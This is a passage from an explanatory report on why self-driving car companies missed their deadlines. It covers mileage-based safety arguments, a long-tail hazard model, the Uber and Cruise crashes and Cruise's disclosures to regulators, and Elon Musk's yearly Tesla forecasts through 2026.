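These figures rest on several assumptions. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, which they said made their results optimistic. They compared the cars with the national average because they had in mind a car that drives everywhere. A service in one suburb would need to be compared with the human rate there. The formulas also assume that every mile is alike and that the car doesn't change, but developers revise their software constantly, and each revision makes the miles driven by earlier versions somewhat weaker evidence of the current car's safety.

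The assumption of a hundred-car fleet matters most. Three thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months. A company could never have gathered that evidence before opening a service, but a large service gathers it through normal operation.

The argument was old by 2016. Two aerospace papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had made it almost 25 years earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND paper cited neither. Anyone who set a date for driverless cars could have known that test miles alone would not show whether they were safe.

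But the RAND calculation does not by itself explain why companies missed their dates. It shows the limits of what a company can prove, and a car can be safe without that proof. Waymo had driven less than a tenth of the 275 million miles when it opened its driverless service near Phoenix in 2020. An explanation of the missed dates also has to cover why the cars took so long to become good enough.

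### Why the last faults take longest

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compared two cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). Each car runs into an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both get a billion miles of testing, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

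Suppose two self-driving cars each fail on average once every million miles, so an observer who knows only their failure rates can't tell them apart. Each is then tested for a billion miles. The first car has 100 kinds of fault, each occurring about once every 100 million miles. Testing exposes each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds of fault, each occurring about once every 100 billion miles. Testing exposes about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between failures from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

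The 100,000 rare faults are an extreme case of what engineers call a long or heavy tail, in which many kinds of situation are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. Koopman warned in his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing failures as they occur.

Real hazards presumably include common ones too, and a simple model can cover both. Number the kinds of hazard from the most common downwards, and let kind k occur c/k² times per mile, so that the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. Engineers fix each kind, perfectly, the first time a car meets it. After T miles the chance that no car has yet met kind k is e^(−cT/k²), so the expected failure rate that remains is the sum, over every k, of (c/k²)·e^(−cT/k²). For large T an integral gives almost the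 same value as the sum. Substituting u = 1/k turns it into c times the integral of e^(−cTu²) from zero to infinity, which is half the area under a bell curve:

remaining failure rate ≈ ½√(πc/T)

T is under a square root, so a hundredfold more miles brings only a tenfold improvement, or one nine.

By contrast, a car might face a short list of equally common hazards, such as 100 kinds that each occur once every 60,000 miles. With N kinds, each occurring at rate q per mile, the expected failure rate after T miles is Nq·e^(−qT), which falls exponentially. The table compares this car with a long-tailed one whose most common hazard occurs once every 1,000 miles (c = 1/1,000). Both begin with a failure about every 600 miles.

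| Miles driven | Miles per failure, long tail | Miles per failure, short list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 36,000 | 10 billion |
| 100 million | 360,000 | Almost certainly no faults left |

At 100,000 miles the long-tailed car is well ahead, because the engineers have already fixed its most common faults. An investor who compared the two cars then would choose the wrong one. By a million miles the engineers have almost certainly fixed every fault on the other car's short list. On the long-tailed car they have fixed about 55 kinds of fault by then, and about 560 by 100 million miles. Each nine therefore also takes ten times as many repairs.

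Forecasters can easily misread this kind of progress. A company that doubled its total mileage every year would gain a nine every six or seven years. A forecaster who assumed that reliability rises in proportion to mileage would expect one in half that time, and couldn't discover the mistake from the company's mileage figures.

The numbers in the model are illustrative. If hazard rates fell as 1/k³, a hundred times as many miles would bring a more than twentyfold improvement, but if they fell as 1/k^1.5, the improvement would be less than fivefold. Koopman had no measured distribution either when he drew the heavy tail in 2018, and he put a question mark in the slide's title. Some later evidence suggests the tail is heavy. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a power law, a curve with the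 same slow decline as the hazard rates in the model, fits the rare extremes in how both human-driven and automated cars behave. But they measured behaviour, and we can't infer from that how many kinds of hazard there are.

In this model, fixing faults one by one always helps, but it eventually takes a very large number of miles. The LessWrong essay concludes that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement", which is too strong for this model. The number of miles a company needs depends on how serious the failures are. If every failure in the model were a police-reported crash, the long-tailed car would match the average human-driven one after about 70 million miles. If every failure killed somebody, it would need 5.5 trillion miles, more than Americans drive in a year.

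### What the model leaves out

Engineers don't have to wait for a car to meet every hazard on the road, because they can replay one near miss thousands of times in simulation, at different speeds and in different weather. Koopman objected that simulators and closed test tracks only test "things you have thought of". Simulations can also be unrealistic, because models fitted to real driving data often fail to reproduce real collision rates, as Chen and colleagues point out. Simulation therefore speeds up work on hazards that engineers can already describe, but helps much less with the rest.

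The model also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of hazard, but a good fix can remove many. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Better data could help the system detect people in both raincoats and work vests, and perhaps in yellow clothes that nobody had listed. If most fixes worked this way, relatively few of them could remove a long tail of rare hazards.

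In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that many hazards will be hard to fix this way because they are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let her cross if she wants to, and then go. But if a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until he turns the sign around. A car may not learn the difference even if its training data includes plenty of signs, poles and people.

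The model also leaves out fixes that fail and fixes that create new faults. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from software that learns the whole driving task with a single network.

The model's largest omission is that a car can fail safely. Suppose the car recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar situations and stops where it does no harm. Dangerous failures fall tenfold at once, an improvement that would otherwise take a hundred times as many miles. Koopman's 2018 talk described one such design, in which a simple, conventionally written "checker" program monitors the learned driving software and triggers a safety response when the car leaves conditions that engineers have specified as safe. Around the same time, Koopman and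 Wagner listed run-time safety monitors among their strategies for safer designs in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. Koopman's slides also promoted commercial tools for finding rare faults, so he had an interest here, but the reasoning doesn't depend on those tools.

Stopping is not always harmless, as San Francisco's fire crews found with Cruise's cars, and a taxi that cannot resume its trip is of little use. Remote assistance addresses the second problem by connecting the stopped car to a person who can help. Of all the things the model leaves out, the combination of stopping and remote assistance has the clearest record of having helped, because existing driverless services rely on it. Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of the industry and argues that, outside tightly limited conditions, robotaxis are not yet viable without it. He also says the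 industry has "already admitted defeat" on handling rare events by training alone, though that is a harsh description of a design choice. Simulation and fixes that generalise probably helped too, since developers relied heavily on both, but outsiders have no good way to measure how much.

Remote assistance has limits. The car has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they weren't trained on. The assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and can still get it wrong. If a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once, there may not be enough assistants.

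### Arguing safety without counting miles

Engineers can often establish that a machine is safe without counting deaths. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain air bags, which carmakers test in laboratories, one component and one temperature at a time. They explain that this works because an air bag is far simpler than a self-driving car and engineers can define the conditions it will face. For self-driving cars, they recommend supplementing road miles with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but warn that even these might not establish safety before release.

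The usual alternative is a safety case, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. A company might list the hazards in one suburb, show how the car handles each, and add test results, monitoring and rules for when to stop. In the abstract for his *ICSE keynote* (2022), Koopman traces how work at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre led to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for such arguments, and notes that developers had focused for decades on making the technology work in everyday situations.

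A safety case needs far fewer miles than the RAND calculation, but the long tail of rare hazards remains a problem for it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that industry standards emphasise identified hazards, while a driverless car works in an open world where some hazards have not been identified. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) suggests that a company could watch for unusual events and near misses, and respond to each before something similar causes a serious crash. It adds that the safety case has to allow for unfamiliar situations that arise together, as they might when a snowstorm hits the whole fleet at once.

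Companies can also measure events that are more common than deaths, such as police-reported crashes. If a fleet has far fewer of these than human drivers do, a few million miles can be enough to show the difference. But using those crashes to estimate deaths requires assuming that the cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. That assumption would be wrong for a car that almost never bumps into anything but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian while driving fast.

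A bolder reply is that waiting for proof is itself dangerous, because people keep dying in ordinary cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published in 2017, adds that cars in widespread use would drive more miles and so improve faster. In the model above, a larger fleet also improves more, but only with the square root of its size, so a fleet ten times as large improves about three times as much. The larger fleet also meets new hazards with the public in and around the cars, so the case for early release is much stronger if the cars can recognise trouble and stop.

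## The deadlines pass, 2018 to 2024

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop, and a safety driver was behind the wheel.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour.

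| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
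| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That mistake alone need not have killed her, since a car should avoid bicycles too. The worse fault was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions, which it needed to predict where the object was heading, every time it changed the object's classification. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, Herzberg repeatedly registered as a new object that was standing still or moving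 along its own lane, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in roughly two seconds at that speed. The software therefore had more than three seconds in which a correct prediction would have let it stop the car within both limits.

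The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The operator got no warning during that second. The software then planned only a gentle slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, and braking that hard from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have taken more than 20 miles an hour off its speed.

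The operator was Uber's main protection against all of this. She spent about a third of her driving time that evening looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. In a later test at the same spot and hour, a police officer could see a person standing by the road from 637 feet away, so the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

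The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Even a much less favourable result, though, would have been better than what happened.

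In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Managers rarely checked the videos of operators at work, but still caught 18 of them breaking its rule on phone use in the eleven months before the crash.

The Tempe crash involved a common hazard, since people cross roads in the middle of the block every day. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians while testing, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had corrected the two prediction faults by September 2018, and in its own simulation the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. If that is right, Uber needed at most six months to fix the faults after the crash gave it a reason to do so.

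The operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The company stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and at no more than 25 miles an hour.

### Waymo orders twenty thousand cars

Nine days after Herzberg's death, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) promised them "in the next few years" and said they could make about a million trips in a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave a tighter schedule of up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, and Fortune (2018) reported that they would join the driverless fleet from 2020. Uber had already announced plans to buy up to 24,000 Volvos, though The Robot Report noted that nobody knew whether it still planned to after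 the crash.

A million trips a day from 20,000 cars means 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, called the figure theoretical, and agreeing to buy "up to" 20,000 cars commits a buyer to very little. Still, Waymo would have had no reason to reserve that many if it had expected to be running only a few hundred in 2022.

Waymo opened its commercial service, Waymo One, on 5 December 2018. KTAR, a Phoenix radio station, reported that it was open to about 200 people from Waymo's existing trial and covered roughly 100 square miles across four suburbs. Waymo (2018) announced that its own trained drivers would supervise the cars "at first". According to KTAR, they were there to make riders more comfortable. That may have been part of the reason, but Waymo took almost two more years to offer the public rides without them, which suggests that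 comfort was not the only reason.

Waymo removed its safety drivers gradually. In the summer of 2019, a few hundred selected customers began taking rides with nobody at the wheel, under nondisclosure agreements, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. Most rides still had an employee on board. Waymo (2020) reported that 5 to 10% of its rides in 2020 were driverless. It was giving between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week before the pandemic, so perhaps 50 to 200 a week were driverless.

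On 8 October 2020 Waymo ended the secrecy around its driverless rides and opened them to all its Phoenix customers, who could bring friends and share what they saw. Until then, outsiders had mostly had to take the company's word that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Phoenix had wide streets and good weather, the conditions Urmson had predicted in 2016 for the first places the cars would reach.

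Waymo took much longer to add cars. At the end of 2024 it had around 700, in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. That is about 2% of the million a day in its 2018 announcement, and about 30 trips per car per day, compared with the 50 announced. Waymo overestimated trips per car by less than a factor of two, but it overestimated the number of cars by a factor of nearly 30.

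### The carmakers retreat

General Motors had promised robotaxis in several cities in 2019. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes Dan Ammann, then GM's president, telling investors in November 2017 that "if we continue on our current rate of change", the technology would be ready in 2019 for the most complex environments. Extrapolating from the current rate of change fails when the technology must handle a long tail of hazards.

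By April 2019 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was declining to repeat the date (White, 2019, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*). In July Ammann, by then running Cruise, withdrew it, saying the cars needed more testing. When asked for a new date, he replied through a spokesman, "As soon as possible" (Krisher, 2019, *GM's Cruise delays autonomous ride service beyond 2019*). He also told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that he had "a clear line of sight" to approval and a launch in San Francisco. Cruise started charging for driverless rides in June 2022, two and a half years after the original deadline, and only in San Francisco.

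Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, was blunter. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," he told the Detroit Economic Club in April 2019, in a speech that Naughton covered for Bloomberg. Hackett kept the 2021 date but said that the car's uses would be narrow and "geo-fenced", meaning confined to a mapped area, "because the problem is so complex". This was a retreat, as newspapers reported, but a smaller one than it sounded. Ford had promised a Level 4 car in 2016, and every Level 4 car has a limited operating domain. Hackett gave up the promise of high volume. A year later Ford moved the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic.

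Two of the companies that had most wanted to replace human drivers then gave up building the technology themselves. In December 2020 Uber agreed to give Aurora, the automated-truck developer, its self-driving division and a $400 million investment in exchange for a stake in the company. Investors had valued the division at $7.25 billion in spring 2019. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, the year when most Lyft rides were supposed to be in self-driving cars. Meanwhile, Tesla kept renewing its forecasts.

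Argo AI, a start-up that Ford and later Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022 after failing to find new investors. It had about 2,000 employees. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved engineers to driver-assistance systems. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself.

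Argo's closure is weaker evidence of a software failure than it looks. Five months earlier, the company had started running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, at least in supervised pilots. But it lacked revenue, and rising interest rates were making investors less patient. Still, investors would probably have kept funding it if they had believed a large driverless service was two years away. Farley's explanation covers both the financial and the technical problem, since a service can be unprofitable because each car still needs too much engineering and too many staff.

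### Why miles per disengagement misled people

While these companies were setting and missing dates, outsiders had few public numbers to check their progress against. The best known came from the disengagement reports that California required every year from companies testing there. Journalists used these numbers to rank the companies.

Waymo led the ranking for 2018 with one disengagement every 11,154 miles. Apple came near the bottom with one every 1.1 miles. But Apple changed its method in July and began also publishing a count of "important" disengagements, which excluded routine ones. Counting only those raised its figure to about 2,000 miles per disengagement, more than a thousand times its figure in the ranking.

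Baidu's average distance between disengagements rose from 206 miles in 2018 to 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo. Its cars may well have improved, but it is implausible that they became almost 90 times as reliable in a year. The 2019 figure was based on six disengagements in 108,000 miles. Waymo drove more than a million miles in California that year, on routes it chose for its own purposes.

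Kyle Vogt, one of Cruise's founders, argued in a 2020 essay called *The Disengagement Myth* that a company can improve its disengagement rate by keeping its cars away from the places where they fail, even though it would learn faster by sending them there. Waymo publicly criticised the measure around the same time. Neither company had been doing badly on it, which makes their objections more believable.

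In the reports for 2022, Cruise recorded one disengagement every 95,901 miles, more than five times Waymo's distance of 17,060. Within a year Cruise had lost its permit, while Waymo was still operating. Cruise's figure came from only nine events, so chance could easily have moved it by a third. It also left out cars carrying paying passengers, because California did not require disengagement reports for commercial service, so the reports were least informative about the cars operating without a human driver.

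The number of miles between interventions could identify a system that was nowhere near ready. A few days after the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting thousands in California. Differences in routes or definitions couldn't plausibly explain the whole gap. But the measure couldn't distinguish a good system from one good enough to run unsupervised, because the difference depends on crashes that happen once in hundreds of thousands of miles.

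### Cruise expands in San Francisco

Cruise carried its first passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in September 2021. It got permits for Phoenix a year later, began work in Austin, and was considering Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In 2023 it had about 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco.

On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected, citing 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. The night after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the street in the North Beach district. Cruise said a music festival across town had overloaded the mobile network, so its staff could not connect to the cars. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. California's DMV asked the company to halve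 its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

The North Beach jam raised the question of how much help the cars got. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every car and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Many readers concluded that people were secretly driving the cars by remote control. Cruise confirmed to CNBC that its cars contacted remote assistants every four to five miles. But it said that staff helped for only 2 to 4% of driving time, that the cars resolved many of the problems themselves before anyone answered, and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars.

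These numbers are consistent with each other. If the cars averaged 12 miles an hour, they called every 20 to 25 minutes, and each call lasted between about 24 seconds and a minute. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would be busy for 30 to 80% of a shift. The 1.5 workers per car must therefore have been mostly people doing other jobs, such as cleaning, charging and collecting stuck cars. Cruise's cars did nearly all of their own driving, but each still requested help a couple of dozen times in a typical shift. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to expand to a dozen cities at once, if only because each new city would bring unfamiliar situations and another network that could fail.

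### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her into the next lane and drove off. An empty Cruise car was coming up that lane at about 19 miles an hour.

The consultancy Exponent reconstructed what happened next for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The woman landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the car slowed by only half a mile an hour in that time. Exponent thought that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

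The car's software then classified the collision as a side impact, because the lidar sensors it used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after a frontal collision with a person but to pull over after a less serious one, to avoid blocking traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

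The car stopped for an instant, then dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. A camera on its left side had her legs in view the whole time, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

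Unlike the crash in Tempe, this one involved a rare event, and it fits Koopman's account of the long tail as new combinations of ordinary things. A hit-and-run, a blocked lidar view and a mapping error had to coincide. Pulling over was a safety feature, but such a feature helps only if the car correctly identifies what has gone wrong, and this car chose the wrong response. Remote assistants could not correct the mistake in time, because the car moved off less than two seconds after hitting the woman. One assistant recalled that it was already pulling over when the scene appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the assistants saw.

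Cruise pointed out that this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Even with no such injuries in five million miles, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one per 1.7 million miles.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The first news reports blamed Cruise alone and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night working on how to correct the story, and they showed reporters a short video of the Nissan's hit-and-run that ended before their own car hit the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on the company's internal messaging system that the car had moved again with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise met any regulator.

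That morning Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA and the DMV. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation makes up most of Cruise's filing, Cruise employees planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". One of the video's nine panels showed the dragging. The internet connection kept failing, so the officials probably did not see the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The connection worked that afternoon, when the city's police, fire and transport officials watched the same video several times, saw the dragging and asked about it.

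The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permit because it considered the cars unsafe and held that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere three days later and recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems for a software update. Vogt, by then chief executive, resigned in November, and in December the company laid off 24% of its staff.

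Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone intended to deceive them. That finding is less reliable because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. Smith also noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The lawyers interviewed 88 people from Cruise and none of the regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had been shown. The press coverage is not much help either, because Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, suspected that most of the journalists whose stories he checked had not read it.

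Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the US Justice Department had opened its own investigation. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that deferred prosecution. Its first written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging. The admission doesn't show what each person in the October meetings intended, but it suggests that a bad internet connection was only a small part of what happened.

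On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the technical work to driver assistance in its own cars.

### Bad software or bad management

Both crashes involved software faults that engineers corrected within months, but managers made the damage much worse. Uber could have tested the same software with two attentive employees per car, and Herzberg would probably have lived. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension of Cruise's permit a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October. The DMV had already cut Cruise's fleet over safety concerns and might have suspended the permit anyway, but Cruise would have had to fix its software without also answering an accusation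 of concealment.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate than this suggests, because slow technical progress puts pressure on managers. Uber moved to one operator per car so it could test more cars. Cruise's parent company was waiting for revenue, and Cruise was adding cities while each of its cars still requested help two or three times an hour. Both companies would have had less reason to do these things if their software had been ready on the promised date.

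The same vote let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco, and both worked under the same state rules on the same streets. Waymo kept its permit and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024, so California law and the general state of the technology cannot explain why Cruise closed. Cruise's management and GM's unwillingness to keep paying explain more. The comparison is only partial, because Waymo's parent, Alphabet, was richer than GM and had been paying for its project since 2009.

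But Waymo was also late. At the end of 2024 it had about 700 cars, though it had spoken of having up to 20,000 within a few years of 2018. It had no fatal test crash like Uber's or scandal like Cruise's, and its parent company never stopped funding it. Bad management can explain which companies dropped out, but not why even the best-run company was late.

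## Tesla's yearly forecasts, 2013 to 2026

Elon Musk has given a new date for self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2013, while most companies that missed a date for self-driving cars gave one replacement or none. His forecasts are the longest series by one person about one system, so they can show whether a forecaster's dates improve as the evidence comes in.

### The dates

In September 2013, Musk said that Tesla should be able to automate 90% of miles driven within three years. The table lists his main statements since then.

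| Said in | Claim | Deadline | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A passenger can fall asleep and wake up at the destination | 2023 | About 9 years | Missed |
| October 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy | October 2018 | 3 years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | December 2017 | 14 months | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | December 2020 | 20 months | Tesla had none |
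| July 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | December 2020 | 5 months | Missed |
| January 2021 | A car more reliable than a human driver | December 2021 | 11 months | Missed |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving, at Level "four or five" | December 2023 | 5 months | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | 5 months | Opened on time, but with safety monitors until January 2026 |
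| April 2025 | Millions of fully autonomous Teslas | December 2026 | 20 months | About 1,800 registered robotaxis in Texas by late November 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi rides for probably half the US population | December 2025 | 5 months | Two areas, with employees in the cars |
| January 2026 | Autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US, and in dozens of major cities | December 2026 | 11 months | Eight metropolitan areas by November |

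In 2014 Musk gave his most cautious date, 2023, which proved the closest of his early forecasts. Passengers could sleep through a ride in part of Austin from January 2026, about two years after that deadline. But by December 2015 he was saying complete autonomy was about two years away, which brought the date forward to 2017. Tesla had just released Autopilot, its driver-assistance system for highways, and that success may have misled him.

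The time Musk allowed fell from three years in 2015 to five months in July 2020, as would be expected if he was getting closer to his goal. In July 2023 he again allowed five months for much the same achievement, which put the deadline three years later than before. Between 2020 and 2023 he nearly always named the end of the current year, so the time he allowed depended mainly on the month in which he spoke.

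The coast-to-coast drive should have been the easiest promise to keep, since it needed only one success. A car that needed help once every 1,000 miles on average would complete the roughly 2,800-mile trip about once in 16 attempts, and Tesla could have made that many. Either its cars needed help much more often than that, or the company lost interest in the drive, though in February 2018 Musk was still promising it within six months.

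In May 2017, Musk explained that a car that works 99.9% of the time isn't good enough, because nobody would fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. He still expected people to be sleeping at the wheel in about two years. In July 2023, he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

Some of his forecasts came true. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home, a day earlier than he had announced. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began in April 2026, as he had forecast, though very slowly. Both forecasts were about single events that Tesla largely controlled, and he made them a few months ahead at most.

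### The technical bet

Waymo equips a limited number of cars with lidar and detailed maps, removes the driver in one area, then adds more areas. Tesla planned to sell ordinary cars with a driver-assistance system and improve the software until it no longer needed the driver. In October 2016 the company said that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. If they did, one software update could have turned every recent Tesla into a robotaxi. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 relied on this reasoning and consisted mostly of cars that customers would own.

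The plan relied on cameras. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was "doomed". The reasoning was that people drive using their eyes, so a car with cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to drive too. But that gives no basis for predicting when the network will be good enough. Camera images don't measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it and sometimes gets it wrong. Lidar does measure distance directly and works in the dark, so it can catch some of those mistakes.

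Lidar was too expensive for a family car in 2016, which was the best reason to do without it. It is now cheap enough to be standard on most Chinese electric cars. Cameras still cost less, but leaving out lidar saves Tesla less than Musk expected.

Tesla also expected to improve its software with data from customers' cars. The cars can send back video of difficult situations, engineers train the network on it, and Tesla sends the new version to every car. These cars encounter more rare hazards than any test fleet could. But in the simple long-tail model, even a hundred times as many miles cuts the failure rate only tenfold.

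Meanwhile, customers had to supervise Tesla's software, a Level 2 system sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that FSD cannot drive the car alone.

### Why supervised miles are weak evidence

A crash rate for supervised driving measures the software and the human together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99% of them. The car crashes once in a million miles, about a third as often as the average American vehicle, which has one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles. Without the driver, it would crash about 30 times as often as the average vehicle. Software that makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes, with a driver who catches only 90% of them, would have the same supervised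 crash rate.

Drivers also choose when to use the system, and they may switch it off in the situations a robotaxi company most needs to know about, such as heavy rain or a confusing junction.

The way Tesla counts crashes adds to the problem. Tesla compares its supervised cars' crashes mainly with a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla's data may omit some of the worst crashes.

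For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver assistance on, according to Fortune (2026). Its robotaxis, with trained monitors aboard, were crashing about once every 57,000 miles. Tesla's software is unlikely to be a hundred times worse in a monitored robotaxi. Much of the difference must come from the kinds of crashes and roads each figure covers, so the first figure can't be used to predict how a driverless service will perform.

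### From Austin to eight metropolitan areas

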